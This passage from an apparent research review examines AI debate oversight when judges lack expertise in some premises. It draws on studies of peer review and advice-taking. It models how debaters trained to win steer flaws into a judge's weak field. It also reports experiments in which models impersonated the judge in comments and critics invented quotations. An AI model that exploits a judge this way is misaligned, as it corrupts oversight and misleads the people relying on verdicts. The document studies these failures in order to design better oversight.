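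A penalty on mixed work is therefore poor evidence of uneven discounting. Distance matters most for a judge who faces an out-of-field premise, and the findings on distance suggest that the judge will be less able to tell good premises from bad ones. The findings conflict on whether the judge will be more lenient or harsher, but the only randomised result suggests leniency.

### How far this carries over to a debate

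Reviewers give one score to a whole work, which may hide how they treated its parts. An entomologist reviewing a proposal that combines mosquito research and economics might be harsh about the mosquito research and generous about the economics, and give the proposal an average score. The crossed experiment would avoid this problem because its judges rate each premise separately.

Reviewers also judge how important a project would be, not just whether its claims are true. A distant evaluator may score a proposal highly because its aim is impressive, without believing that every step will work. Boudreau and colleagues compare the distances between the evaluators in their competition, who were all accomplished medical researchers, to those between subfields. An economist judging entomology would be much further from their own field than these evaluators were.

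The most important difference between peer review and debate is that a reviewer usually works without a debater pointing out flaws. If outsiders are lenient because they overlook faults, a debater who names those faults should make them stricter. Evaluators do seem to give criticism particular weight. In *When Do Experts Listen to Other Experts?*, they were more likely to lower a score after seeing harsher scores than to raise it after seeing kinder ones.

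An opponent might even make an outsider judge more strictly than a specialist, although the outsider would have been more lenient without the debate. Suppose a premise has three minor faults, and a specialist would notice all three but an outsider only one. The opponent lists all three and adds two objections that sound serious but are wrong. The specialist dismisses the false objections and still counts three faults, but the outsider cannot tell which are real and may count five.

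Researchers could test this by repeating the grant competition and attaching a written critique to a random half of the proposals, for both groups to read. If outsiders were lenient because they missed faults, the critique should lower their scores more than the specialists'. If the two groups then gave equal scores, the critique would have corrected the leniency. If the outsiders gave lower scores than the specialists, they would be discounting the unfamiliar work too heavily.

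## How experts weigh claims from other fields

Peer review records show how strictly experts score unfamiliar work, but rarely why. Psychologists have studied several processes that could make a judge too strict or too lenient with a premise from another field. Many of their experiments used students or members of the public, so they are better evidence of how people in general treat unfamiliar claims than of how experts do.

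### How far people move towards advice

People tend to give someone else's opinion less weight than their own. Yaniv and Kleinberger (2000), in *Advice Taking in Decision Making*, called this egocentric discounting. The usual measure is the weight of advice, which is how far a person moves from their first estimate towards an adviser's:

weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate)

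A person who ignores the advice scores 0, one who adopts it scores 1, and one who gives the two opinions equal weight scores 0.5.

Yaniv (2004), in *Receiving Other People's Advice*, asked 30 students to date 15 historical events, then showed them another student's estimate for each and let them revise their own. In the sample question, the student dates the opening of the Suez Canal to 1905 and the adviser dates it to 1830. Averaging the two would bring the student within two years of the correct date, 1869. But the students gave advice an average weight of only 0.27, which would move this estimate to 1885. They had no good reason to favour their own estimates, because the advisers were slightly more accurate on average and the students earned a bonus for accuracy.

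Bailey, Leon and colleagues (2022), in *A meta-analysis of the weight of advice in decision-making*, combined 129 datasets from 17,296 people and found an average weight of 0.39. The average was 0.32 when the adviser's description suggested poor advice, 0.37 when it was neutral and 0.48 when it suggested good advice. The true figures may be lower, because Bailey and colleagues found signs that some studies with low weights were missing from the published record. An early review had put the average at 0.2 to 0.3, according to *Advice taking when the stakes are high* (2025).

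Weights this low would change the verdict in the three-premise model. To reach the right answer in that model, the judge had to move at least 61% of the way from 0.5 to the warranted credence of 0.9 on both out-of-field premises. A judge who moved only 48% of the way, the average weight given to a well-regarded adviser, would wrongly vote no. The comparison is rough because Yaniv's students knew about as much as their advisers, while an economist who knows nothing about mosquitoes has little reason to stay near 0.5.

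An average weight can also hide very different responses. Helmer, Ventura and colleagues, in *When and Why Advice-Taking Strategies Differ*, analysed more than 100,000 responses from 49 studies. Overall, people most often compromised between their own estimate and the advice, but in some studies they more often ignored the advice. A judge might likewise dismiss the evidence for one premise and give full weight to the evidence for another.

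Egocentric discounting may be weaker outside a judge's field than inside it. Yaniv suggested that people discount advice because they can recall the reasons for their own opinion but not the adviser's. If so, people who know more would discount advice more, because they can recall more reasons. In his first study, the more accurate half of the students gave advice a weight of 0.20, and the less accurate half gave it 0.33. In a second study, the corresponding weights were 0.17 and 0.49 when the advice was far from the student's own estimate.

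An entomologist has many reasons to weigh against a debater's claim about mosquitoes, but few to weigh against a claim about the value of lost work. If the entomologist behaves like Yaniv's students, the claim about lost work will change their opinion more. This is only an inference, because Yaniv compared different people on the same questions, not the same people in two fields.

Ignoring advice also differs from doubting a premise, because a judge who ignores the debaters stays near their own starting opinion, which may be too favourable to the premise as easily as too hostile. Debaters give reasons as well as conclusions, so they can narrow the gap that Yaniv described if the judge can follow those reasons.

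A debater's reputation could more directly affect how a judge weighs premises outside the judge's field. Yaniv and Kleinberger found that people form a view of an adviser quickly and that a good reputation may be easier to lose than to gain. If a debater makes a careless mistake about mosquito breeding, a judge who is an entomologist may then distrust the debater's economic claims, which the judge cannot check, even if the evidence for them is sound.

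### Feeling like an expert

Experts may listen less to others because they feel entitled to be dogmatic. In *When self-perceptions of expertise increase closed-minded cognition*, Ottati, Price and colleagues (2015) reported six experiments in which situations that made people feel highly expert also made them more closed-minded. They argued that social norms allow experts to be dogmatic. But Calin-Jageman (2018) repeated experiments from the study and found the effect with only some of the methods of making people feel expert, so how often it occurs in ordinary life is uncertain.

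Even if feeling like an expert reliably makes people closed-minded, it would not necessarily make judges discount premises from outside their field. An entomologist who feels expert only about insects should be harder to persuade about insects. Closed-mindedness would make them discount claims from economics only if their feeling of expertise spread to economics.

Research on overclaiming, which means claiming to know things that do not exist, suggests that people's sense of their own expertise is fairly specific to a subject. For *When Knowledge Knows No Bounds* (2015), Atir, Rosenzweig and Dunning asked 100 people how much they knew about personal finance in general and about 15 financial terms, three of which were invented, such as "annualized credit". People who rated their knowledge of personal finance highly were more likely to claim familiarity with the invented terms, regardless of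 how much they actually knew. In another study, people who thought they knew a subject well, such as biology, overclaimed in that subject specifically.

Warning people that some terms were fictitious did not remove the pattern. The researchers also changed how knowledgeable some participants felt by giving them an easy quiz about American cities. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *Self-Proclaimed Experts More Vulnerable to the Illusion of Knowledge*, these participants rated their knowledge of geography more highly than those who took a hard quiz or none. They were then more likely to say they knew of places that do not exist, such as Cashmere, Oregon.

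Genuine knowledge of a topic offers some protection against overclaiming and overconfidence. Atir, Rosenzweig and Dunning (2024), in *Does expertise protect against overclaiming false knowledge?*, pooled 17 of their own studies and found that people who knew more about a topic overclaimed less, although the researchers called the protection modest. Han and Dunning (2024), in *Metaknowledge of Experts Versus Nonexperts*, compared experts and non-experts in climate science, psychological statistics and investment. The experts were less overconfident overall, but they were at least as confident in their wrong answers as non-experts were in theirs.

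These findings make a judge's own field a less reliable baseline than it might seem. A biologist may accept an invented biological term because it sounds familiar, or hold a mistaken belief about cells more confidently than a physicist would. A difference in how the biologist judges claims about biology and physics could then partly reflect errors about biology.

In *Epistemic Trespassing*, the philosopher Ballantyne (2019) examines experts who judge questions outside their field. One of his examples is Linus Pauling, a chemist who won two Nobel Prizes and later promoted large doses of vitamin C as a treatment for cancer and the common cold. According to Ballantyne, these trespassers may lack the other field's evidence, its skills or both. They may defend themselves by arguing that their own skills transfer, but someone who lacks the other field's skills is badly placed to tell whether that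 is true.

Ballantyne also pointed out that many questions belong to several fields, which makes trespassing hard to avoid. The judge of the mosquito debate has to trespass because the protocol requires a verdict on the whole question. Ballantyne argued from cases and did not measure how often experts trespass or which mistakes they make. Pauling trusted a medical claim too much, but an equally overconfident chemist might have dismissed a good one.

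### Equations and mechanisms as signs of quality

Readers who cannot check a technical argument may treat its technicality as a sign of quality. In *The nonsense math effect*, Eriksson (2012) asked 200 people with postgraduate degrees and experience of reading research to each judge the quality of two published studies from their abstracts, one in evolutionary anthropology and one in sociology. Eriksson had added a sentence from an unrelated paper to one of the abstracts. Good Authority's *The Nonsense Math Effect* (2013) quotes the sentence, which introduced an equation "to describe sequential effects" and made no sense in either abstract.

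Participants tended to rate the research more highly when its abstract included the equation. Eriksson did not find this effect among people with degrees in mathematics, science, technology or medicine. The study is more relevant to expertise mismatch than most studies of laypeople, because all the participants had advanced training but some had not been trained to assess the mathematics.

The evidence for a difference between fields is weaker than the evidence for the overall effect. Dividing 200 people by degree leaves fairly small groups, and the lack of a clear effect in one group does not show that the group differs from another. People within a broad field also vary a lot. An economist, for example, counts as a social scientist but usually knows more mathematics than many biologists. The participants also rated the quality of research, and a reader might admire a study's methods without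 believing its conclusion.

Detail from a more fundamental science, meaning one that deals with smaller components or more basic processes, can have a similar appeal. According to *Does expertise moderate the seductive allure of reductive explanations?* (2019), Hopkins, Weisberg and Taylor found in 2016 that non-experts are too attracted to explanations containing such detail, even when it is irrelevant. For example, people prefer an explanation of a biological phenomenon that mentions chemistry, even when the chemistry explains nothing.

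Length explains only part of this. Weisberg, Taylor and Hopkins (2015), in *Deconstructing the seductive allure of neuroscience explanations*, asked 322 people to judge explanations of psychological findings, some with irrelevant neuroscience. People found longer explanations more satisfying and, independently of length, those with neuroscience. A word limit on debaters would therefore remove only part of the advantage.

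The size of the neuroscience effect is uncertain. Väth and colleagues (2024) tried to replicate the 2008 finding in an online experiment with 430 people of varying expertise. According to Psych Safety's *Replicating the 'Seductive Allure of Neuroscience Explanations' Effect*, the effect was much weaker than in the original, and people at every level of expertise rated good explanations above bad ones. Irrelevant detail may therefore raise ratings a little (a shift in leaning, in signal detection terms) while leaving people's ability to tell good explanations from bad (discernment) largely intact.

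In the mosquito debate, a debater might tell the economist which proteins *Wolbachia* alters in the mosquito's cells, although this does not show whether the bacterium will survive a change of larvicide. The detail could make the persistence premise more convincing to the economist, while an entomologist would be more likely to notice that it is irrelevant.

### Scores from another discipline

The closest field experiment on how experts treat opinions from other disciplines took place in a competition for medical research proposals. In *Social Influence among Experts*, Teplitskiy, Ranu and colleagues recruited faculty from seven American medical schools to review 47 proposals for using computation to solve health problems. The reviewers, who did not know who had written the proposals, each gave an overall score from 1 to 8. Then 247 of them saw scores attributed to other reviewers and could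 change their own.

The researchers invented these scores and presented them as a range, such as 2 to 5, that lay entirely above or below the reviewer's own score. They randomly attributed the scores to either life scientists who worked on topics similar to the reviewer's or data science researchers. They then classed each actual reviewer as a life scientist or a data scientist, so the invented scores appeared to come from either the reviewer's own discipline or the other one.

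Reviewers changed their score in 47.1% of these reviews, usually by one point. In 30 control reviews, where they saw only their own score again, nobody changed it. The other reviewers' supposed discipline made almost no difference. Reviewers changed 48.1% of scores when it matched their own and 46.1% when it did not.

This is evidence against a strong general distrust of other disciplines, but it does not rule out a moderate one. A rough 95% confidence interval for the difference, calculated from the published counts, runs from 8 percentage points in favour of the other discipline to 12 in favour of the reviewer's own.

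Equal treatment may also hide some bias. Two people from the same discipline are likely to make similar mistakes, so a reviewer who wants to be accurate should learn more from an outsider's score than from a colleague's. Teplitskiy and colleagues suggest that reviewers may have recognised this but also favoured their own group, with the two tendencies cancelling out. Alternatively, reviewers may have ignored the discipline label, or the researchers may have assigned some of them to the wrong discipline.

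The experiment differs from a debate in two ways. Reviewers saw scores without reasons, so they had no unfamiliar argument to assess. The scores also covered whole proposals that combined medicine and computing, and a medical reviewer might defer more to a data scientist's opinion of a proposal's data than to a data scientist's opinion of the entire proposal. The researchers cite earlier work on review panels in which members deferred to whichever discipline a piece of work came from.

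Reviewers' original scores and citation records had a larger effect than discipline. Reviewers lowered very good scores 64% of the time but raised very bad ones only 24% of the time. The most highly cited tenth of reviewers changed their scores 24% less often than the rest. If debate judges behave similarly, a judge who has turned against a premise will be hard to persuade, whichever field the premise comes from, and a very eminent judge may be harder to persuade than others.

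### How a layperson can choose between two experts

Goldman (2001), in *Experts: Which Ones Should You Trust?*, proposed five kinds of evidence that a layperson could use to choose between two experts who disagree: the arguments the experts exchange, the agreement of other experts, qualifications or assessments by people who can recognise expertise, signs of bias, and each expert's record of being right. A judge has the same problem when AI debaters dispute a premise outside the judge's field, but several of these cues lose their value.

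*Authors' academic but not personal expertise or gender affect message credibility* reports that people find scientific texts more credible when they believe the authors have academic expertise. In many debate experiments, however, the two debaters are copies of the same model, so they have the same test scores in entomology, and instructing one to write as an entomologist gives it no extra knowledge.

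Looking for bias doesn't help the judge decide which debater to believe. Goldman's layperson might discover that a company pays one of the experts, and so trust that expert less. But two debaters trained to win are both biased toward their own side, so the judge has reason to be equally wary of both.

Another expert's agreement is further evidence for a claim only if that expert would be less likely to agree if the claim were false. Goldman's example is followers who believe whatever their leader says, so their agreement adds nothing to the leader's. Copies of an AI model can be redundant in the same way. If a model endorses 80% of true claims in a field and 20% of false ones, its endorsement raises even odds that a claim is true to 4 to 1. If a hundred copies always give the same answer, hearing from all of them still leaves the odds at 4 to 1.

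Research published by people is more independent of the debaters, and a judge can ask how much of it supports each side. But each debater will choose the studies that help its case, as with Niterói and Rio.

Goldman thought past performance might be a layperson's best evidence of which expert to trust. Someone who cannot calculate when an eclipse will happen can still see whether an astronomer's prediction comes true. Past performance is harder to use with debaters because experimenters often assign them a side at random, so a debater's position will be correct half the time, however much it knows.

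A record of how often the debater's individual statements were true would be more useful. Developers could ask specialists in each field to check a sample of statements from past debates. If both debaters are the same model, they will share this record, so the judge cannot use it to decide which of them is right about a disputed premise. The judge could still use it to decide how far to trust a claim that neither disputes. The model's accuracy might be very different in entomology than in economics.

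Arguments are the cue that carries over best to AI debate. Goldman distinguished between understanding an argument directly and drawing conclusions from how the exchange went, for example when one expert answers every objection and the other leaves several unanswered. He warned that a polished performance may show skill in debating more than knowledge of the subject. Using two copies of one model reduces this problem because they have the same debating skill. If one copy repeatedly fails to answer an objection, a weaker position is the more likely explanation.

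This inference is weaker when the judge comes from another field, because a false answer to an objection may sound simple and complete while the true answer depends on technical evidence.

Judges may also consider how confident a source sounds, which is not among Goldman's five kinds of evidence. FORRT's *Believe Me, I Have No Idea What I'm Talking About* records a replication by Løhre and colleagues (2024) in which expert sources were somewhat more persuasive (by 0.28 standard deviations) when they expressed certainty. The effect for non-expert sources was smaller and not statistically significant. An AI debater can sound certain about anything, so its tone is useful evidence only if training has made its confidence match its accuracy.

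### Which premises are likely to gain or lose

Judges are most likely to give a premise more credence than it deserves when they have no opinion about it and it comes with technical detail they cannot assess. Equations should add most to a premise's persuasiveness when the judge has little mathematical training, and molecular or neural mechanisms when the judge comes from outside the natural sciences. On the mosquito question, an economist would therefore be more prone to overrate the entomological premise. A judge trained in law or history could overrate an epidemiological model for the same reason.

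Experts are more likely to reject a premise from another field when it concerns an everyday matter. Most people have some opinion about what a working day is worth or whether residents would welcome the release of mosquitoes, and they can weigh that opinion against the evidence. Few outsiders have an opinion about egg survival. Social science premises may therefore meet more resistance from other fields than premises in physics or molecular biology, even when the evidence is equally strong.

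However, Bailey and colleagues found that people who knew nothing special about the adviser moved 55% of the way towards advice on subjective or uncertain quantities, such as forecasts, and only 35% on quantities with a definite answer. An entomologist who regards the value of lost work as a matter of opinion might therefore accept the economist's figure more readily than a measurement.

The evidence that experts generally lean towards leniency is better than the evidence for any ranking of fields. Boudreau and colleagues found leniency among randomly assigned grant reviewers, and Teplitskiy and colleagues found no clear penalty for opinions from another discipline. The ranking is extrapolated from students' guesses about dates and readers' ratings of short texts. It also doesn't account for the opposing debater. Nobody told Eriksson's participants that the equation was meaningless, but in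 a debate the opponent could say so, and the debater who had used it could insist that it mattered.

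## What debaters trained to win learn about a judge's weak fields

Most of the evidence so far shows how judges respond to debaters who had never practised on them. Training gives debaters that practice by rewarding whatever wins before the same judge. A judge who makes few errors on average may then make many, because training steers debaters towards the cases the judge gets wrong.

### How a small average error grows

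Suppose a judge catches 90% of the flaws in in-field premises and 50% of those in out-of-field premises. A flaw is then five times as likely to get past the judge in an out-of-field premise (50% versus 10%). If an untrained debater defending a wrong answer puts the flaw in an out-of-field premise one time in ten, the judge catches 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 86% of flaws.

In a crude model of training, each round multiplies the frequency of each kind of argument by how often it wins. The odds that a flaw is in a premise outside the judge's field then grow fivefold per round, from 1:9 to 125:9 after three rounds.

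| Rounds of training | Share of flaws in out-of-field premises | Share of all flaws the judge catches |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 86% |
| 1 | 36% | 76% |
| 2 | 74% | 61% |
| 3 | 93% | 53% |

The judge is no worse than before, and the debater doesn't need to know the judge's field, because it only has to repeat what won. Real training algorithms change a model more gradually but in the same direction. Replacing the judge with a model that predicts human verdicts would not help if most of those verdicts came from economists, because the model would also learn their leniency toward claims about mosquitoes.

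A debater gains from hiding flaws only when a flawed argument is its best option. This happens when the protocol assigns it the wrong answer or when the question is too hard for it to solve. If the judge accepts 85% of sound arguments, a debater that can find the right answer and is free to defend it will win more often by doing so.

Debaters can also exploit a judge who is too strict. If false objections defeat 5% of sound premises in the judge's field and 25% of sound premises outside it, training will teach the opponent to attack premises outside the field. Elasky and colleagues consider wrong acceptances more harmful in training because they teach a model that flawed reasoning is acceptable, while wrong rejections only withhold reward from good answers. But in a zero-sum debate, a wrong rejection also rewards the opponent for a false objection.

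### When an honest opponent cancels the advantage

An honest opponent can point out the flaw, but this helps only if the judge can act on the correction. Suppose the opponent notices 95% of flaws, and a judge who has missed a flaw accepts the correction 90% of the time in every field. An out-of-field flaw now succeeds 0.5 × (1 − 0.95 × 0.9) ≈ 7% of the time, and an in-field flaw about 1.5%. The out-of-field flaw is still five times as likely to succeed, but a debater would gain little from using either.

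If the judge instead accepts only 40% of corrections about out-of-field premises, a flaw there succeeds 31% of the time, about 21 times as often as an in-field flaw. The opponent has made successful flaws rarer both in and out of the judge's field, but has also made the out-of-field premise a relatively more attractive place to put one.

The judge cannot fix this by accepting every correction, because an opponent rewarded for winning will also offer false corrections to sound premises. The judge has to tell true corrections from false ones, which they lack the expertise to do outside their field.

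The economist judging the mosquito debate can check an opponent's arithmetic but not a disputed claim about larvicides. Training will therefore probably favour flaws outside the judge's field that only someone who knows that field can confirm, even after someone points them out.

### A debate with a budget for errors

*Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight* (Irving, 2025) proposed a way for debate to tolerate some of a judge's errors. The theory represents the human judge as a function *H* that takes a question and returns a probability for each possible answer. An ideal procedure would reach a safe conclusion by asking *H* a great many questions, but that would take too long, so debate skips most of them.

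The procedure can overcome random errors by asking enough questions. Systematic errors are harder because they recur, so the procedure has to reach its conclusion through different questions that the judge answers correctly. Irving considered this requirement demanding and replaced it with the weaker assumption that the judge is wrong on at most a fraction ε of questions drawn from some distribution μ, and that nobody knows which ones.

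In the protocol, Alice argues that a statement is true and Bob tries to refute it. Bob chooses a rule *R* that marks certain questions, and may rewrite the judge's answer to any marked question. The rule must satisfy

Pr(*R*(*x*) = 1) ≤ ε, for questions *x* drawn from μ.

Bob's rewriting represents the judge making errors in the worst possible places. If both debaters have unlimited ability, Alice can win only if she has an argument that survives those errors.

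For example, with 1,000 equally common questions and an ε of 1%, Bob can rewrite ten answers. If Alice's case for the mosquito programme depends on three answers, one for each premise, Bob can win by rewriting one of them. Alice is safe if each premise has 11 separate answers that would each establish it alone. The protocol therefore rejects some true conclusions, including any that depend on a single expert judgement.

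Bob's rule would be too large to write down, so Irving suggested saving a copy of Bob, called Cliff, and asking Cliff whether to mark each question. Cliff starts fresh for each question, and the protocol tests him on questions sampled from μ to check that he does not mark too many. Cliff must have worked out a great deal in advance, and Irving was not sure how to avoid that. It is also unclear what the protocol guarantees when the debaters' abilities are limited.

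### Steering towards the questions a judge gets wrong

The error rate ε depends on which questions are counted. Irving distinguished the natural distribution, such as the questions people normally receive, from the induced distribution, the questions that reach the judge once the debaters have learned to play well. He warned that trained debaters could concentrate on strange questions that are only a tiny part of the natural distribution. People could then answer nearly all of their usual questions correctly and still be wrong about most of what the debaters ask them.

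Debaters trained to win can raise a judge's error rate by moving disputes into the judge's weak field. Suppose entomology makes up 2% of the questions an economist normally receives, and the economist gets half of those wrong and everything else right. The overall error rate is 1%. If the debaters steer every dispute to entomology, the error rate rises to 50%, and if they find the particular questions the economist gets wrong, it approaches 100%.

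Developers can always run the trained debaters to see what distribution of questions reaches the judge, but they still have to assume or measure how often the judge gets those questions wrong. An error rate measured before training may be a poor estimate of the judge's error rate on the questions that come up afterwards.

In a comment on Irving's post, Wei Dai asked how anyone could set ε by experiment, since many of the questions have no known answers to check the judge against. Irving replied that developers could sometimes estimate the judge's error rate by spending more to get more accurate answers, for example from teams with more expertise and more time. This requires knowing μ, which Irving said was hard. Alternatively, developers could raise ε until the system stopped making progress on its task, then lower it a little. Irving conceded that this option "isn't amazing". It finds the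 largest error rate that the system can guard against while still making progress, which may be smaller than the judge's true error rate.

The first option suits expertise mismatch fairly well, because other people often have the expertise the judge lacks. Entomologists could answer a sample of the mosquito questions that the economist judged, and developers could then estimate a separate error rate ε for each field. Another commenter, Roger Dearnaley, argued that a theory of human error should account for a person's skills, the difficulty of the task, tiredness and manipulation, which a single rate leaves out.

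Wei Dai's deeper objection was that if Bob chooses which questions to mark after seeing the topic, he may be able to rewrite every answer that bears on it, because questions on one topic are a tiny fraction of all possible questions. Irving's reply did not address this, and in the version with Cliff, Bob does see the question first. If μ covers everything people might ask, all the questions about one city's mosquitoes would fit easily within a 1% budget, and Alice could hardly ever win. A narrower μ would avoid this, but developers would have to justify where they drew its boundary.

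### Choosing where the falsehood goes

*Judge hacking in recursive debate protocols* (Voudouris, Witte and Akata, 2026) examines the same danger. A recursive debate breaks a disputed claim into smaller ones and continues with one of them, as in the prime-counting game. According to Carro and colleagues, Voudouris, Witte and Akata show that systematic judge errors could let a dishonest debater win, and think that diverse juries might reduce this risk. They also argue that a protocol has to withstand the worst claims a debater can reach, not just perform well on average.

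The worst case is much worse than the average when a debater has many claims to choose from. Suppose a judge errs on 2% of in-field claims and 20% of out-of-field claims, and a dishonest debater can steer the debate to any of ten claims in either field. If the errors are independent, the chance that the judge is wrong about at least one of the ten is 1 − 0.98¹⁰ ≈ 18% in the judge's own field and 1 − 0.8¹⁰ ≈ 89% in the other.

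The honest opponent cannot always prevent this by choosing where the debate goes next, because the dishonest debater decides where to put the falsehood. A debater defending the mosquito programme could describe the economics and the epidemiology fairly and make a false claim only about egg survival. The opponent would then have to contest the one premise that the economist cannot assess.

Carro and colleagues acknowledge that their own debates do not test worst cases, because they gave the debaters fixed statements to defend.

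### Training with and without an opponent

The best evidence on whether an opponent limits judge hacking comes from the 2026 training experiment by Kenton and colleagues. They trained a model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class on competition-style mathematics problems, with the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite as a fixed judge. They compared debate with a baseline in which the judge assessed each solution without hearing from a critic. They used the problems' known answers to measure hacking but not to calculate rewards in either condition.

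In the baseline, the judge's approval kept rising while accuracy peaked and then fell. The model learned to insert comments that impersonated the judge or a critic. By 30% of the way through training, it did this about 90% of the time, and almost always by the 60% mark. The judge's written assessments shrank from 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial.

With a critic, the model did not develop these habits, and its accuracy levelled off instead of falling. Its peak accuracy was 74.7%, compared with 72.6% for the baseline and 77.3% for a model trained on the correct answers, so debate closed about 45% of the gap between those two. Kenton and colleagues consider the lasting accuracy more important than the higher peak, because developers who do not know the right answers cannot tell when to stop training.

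Debate may also remove some of the incentive to deceive. When Kenton and colleagues instructed the model to give wrong answers, training still raised its accuracy to about the usual peak. They suggest that solving the problem was an easier way to win than defending a mistake. But the same happened without a critic, so debate was not essential. A model that cannot solve the problem also cannot win this way.

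The critic also exploited the judge. Before the researchers limited the length of its objections, it wrote long ones and won almost every debate, and Kenton and colleagues report that accuracy collapsed. A limit of up to 150 words prevented this, but may also have kept the critic from explaining subtle errors. Even with the limit, the critic learned to quibble over the wording of problems and rarely conceded late in training, although in some runs the researchers had told it to confirm correct solutions.

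Kenton and colleagues can tolerate a dishonest critic because developers would keep only the first debater's opening answer after training. They compare the critic to a lawyer who argues as strongly as possible whatever the facts. But on a question that spans fields, the critic's lies could still distort the opening answer. If false objections to evidence from entomology often persuade a judge who is an economist, the first debater may learn to leave that evidence out even when it is sound.

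### An opponent who knows the answer but cannot get it across

Kenton and colleagues also tested whether a critic could learn to convince the judge of the truth. They used the known answers to reward one critic for correctly classifying solutions as right or wrong, and it learned to do this accurately. They rewarded another for getting the judge to reach the correct verdict, and it improved only slowly. They suspect this was because the judge was too stubborn or too inconsistent.

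An honest opponent faces this difficulty when a premise lies outside the judge's field. Here it arose even though the judge knew the subject fairly well and solved about two-thirds of the problems on its own. An economist hearing about egg survival would have much less knowledge to rely on.

Another experiment weakened the judge by switching off its private reasoning and limiting its response to fewer than 50 words. Without a critic, the model learned to exploit this judge faster than the normal one. When a critic was added, it often invented quotations from the solution or falsely claimed that the solution's author had misread the problem, and the judge was easily swayed. Letting the author reply raised accuracy almost to the level of debates with the normal judge.

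A right of reply might similarly help a judge who is weak in one field. But an invented finding about mosquito eggs is harder to check than an invented quotation, which even a weak judge can compare with the solution once someone has challenged it. To check the finding, the judge would have to look up the research and understand it.

### What sets the pace of judge hacking

Kenton and colleagues suspect that a model trained hard against any fixed judge, however intelligent, will learn to exploit the judge's errors unless something prevents it. The speed and extent of this exploitation might depend on the judge's own ability or on the gap between the judge and the model it assesses. *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?* (Wang, 2026) compared these two explanations using 12 pairings of small models and judges on school mathematics, with no opposing debater. The models had 0.5 or 1.5 billion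 parameters, and all but one of the judges were at least as large as the model they assessed.

In one typical pairing, the judge's acceptance rate rose from 57% to 91% while the model's accuracy on new problems fell from 33% to 25%. Most of the accepted wrong answers were fluent solutions with an ordinary mistake. For example, one of the strongest judges in the experiment accepted a solution that correctly worked out that three people had drawn 5, 8 and 28 pictures but gave the total as 31 instead of 41.

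Judges that were better at telling right answers from wrong ones before training accepted fewer wrong answers by the end (rank correlation −0.69, 95% interval −0.94 to −0.14). The gap between judge and model did not explain how quickly judges came to accept wrong answers. In one comparison, a 3-billion-parameter judge had a larger advantage over its model than a 7-billion-parameter judge had over a different one. Yet the smaller judge accepted half of the wrong answers it would at first have rejected after about 26 training steps, while the larger judge took about 90. Wang cautions that 12 pairings are too few to separate the two explanations formally.

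If the judge's discernment does determine the depth of hacking, being a good judge overall may offer little protection in a weak field. An economist with an excellent record on economic premises could still accept most of the flawed entomological premises that a trained debater offers. The experiment cannot confirm this because it covered only one subject.

None of this training work varied whether the judge's expertise matched the field of the premise. Kenton and colleagues also used only mathematics, and Irving's protocol treats questions from all fields alike. Brown, Kirch and colleagues came closest. They simulated judges that were lenient only on health questions, and found that the more lenient the judge was, the less training corrected a critic's failure to challenge false health answers. Developers could look for the same pattern in an ordinary debate by recording the field of each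 decisive premise and checking whether a growing share come from the judge's weak fields as training continues.

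## Panels of judges from different fields

Training pushes debaters towards the fields a judge does not know, so one remedy is to appoint a panel that covers every field. If the city with the mosquito question appointed an entomologist, an epidemiologist and an economist, each premise would have one judge who understands it and two who do not, so the verdict would depend heavily on how the panel combines its members' opinions.

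Researchers have proposed panels for debate but have barely tested them. Carro and colleagues report that Voudouris, Witte and Akata leave four questions open about the juries they propose: whether judges' confidence is accurate enough to weight their votes, how diverse the judges should be, whether they should talk to each other, and whether people and AI models should serve together. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) raises similar questions about human raters in its research agenda *Cognitive Science*.

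### Majority votes and weighted votes

The simplest kind of panel votes without discussion, and the majority wins. The Marquis de Condorcet gave the classic argument for majorities in 1785. Suppose that each of *n* judges, where *n* is odd, has the same probability *p* of being right, and that their errors are independent. The majority is then right with probability

*P* = Σ C(*n*, *k*) *p*ᵏ (1 − *p*)ⁿ⁻ᵏ, summed from *k* = (*n* + 1)/2 to *k* = *n*,

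where C(*n*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* judges out of *n*. If *p* is above 0.5, *P* approaches 1 as the panel grows. For example, if each judge is right 70% of the time, a majority is right 78% of the time on a panel of three and 90% on a panel of nine.

If *p* is below 0.5, a larger panel does worse. Judges who are each right 40% of the time produce a correct majority 35% of the time on panels of three and 27% of the time on panels of nine. *p* could fall below 0.5 if the debaters have learned which false arguments convince people from outside a field.

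Equal votes also waste the knowledge of the better judges. If errors are independent, and each judge is equally accurate whichever answer is correct, the ideal weight for a judge's vote is

*w* = ln(*p* / (1 − *p*)).

The panel adds up the weights behind each answer and, if the two answers were equally likely to begin with, picks the one with the larger total. A judge who is right 90% of the time gets a weight of 2.20, one who is right 60% of the time gets 0.41, and one who guesses gets 0. Six judges at 60% would all have to agree to outvote one judge at 90%.

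### One specialist and two outsiders

Suppose the entomological premise contains a flaw. The entomologist has a 90% chance of catching it, and the economist and the epidemiologist each have a 50% chance. A majority catches the flaw if both outsiders notice it (25% of the time), or if exactly one of them does and the entomologist does too (0.5 × 0.9 = 45%). The panel therefore catches the flaw 70% of the time, less often than the entomologist alone.

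The panel still does better than a single judge who covers all three fields. That judge would catch 63% of flaws on average, and only 50% once the debaters had learned to avoid the judge's own field. The panel catches 70% in every field, so the debaters gain nothing by favoring one field over another.

Each outsider would have to catch 75% of flaws for the majority to match the specialist. At that level, an outsider's ideal weight is ln 3 = 1.10, exactly half of the specialist's. If the outsiders are less accurate than this, the majority does worse than the specialist alone.

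Weighted votes would solve the problem if the weights could change with the premise. The entomologist should have a weight of 2.20 on whether *Wolbachia* persists and 0 on what a lost working day is worth. A single vote on the whole question does not allow this, because a vote against the mosquito programme might rest on either premise. The panel would have to work out which premise the debate depended on, or vote on each premise separately.

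Judges could instead supply the weights by stating their confidence. Outsiders who know they are guessing would say 50%, and the formula would give their votes no weight. But if the panel adds up confidence scores instead, two outsiders at 50% have a total of 100 and outvote a specialist at 90%. Even with the ideal formula, two outsiders who each claim 80% confidence outvote the specialist, and people are often confident when they are wrong.

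A panel could also require more than a majority to accept a premise. If one objection is enough to reject it, the three judges catch 97.5% of flaws, because a flaw gets through only if all three miss it. But if each judge also objects to 10% of sound premises, the panel would reject 27% of them, compared with 3% under majority voting. An answer that depends on three sound premises would survive only 39% of the time.

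### Judges who make the same mistakes

Condorcet's argument fails if judges tend to be wrong about the same things. A standard formula from survey statistics shows how much information a panel loses. If the average correlation between two judges' errors is ρ, then *n* judges are worth about

*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)ρ)

independent votes. With no correlation, nine judges are worth nine votes. With perfect correlation, they are worth one.

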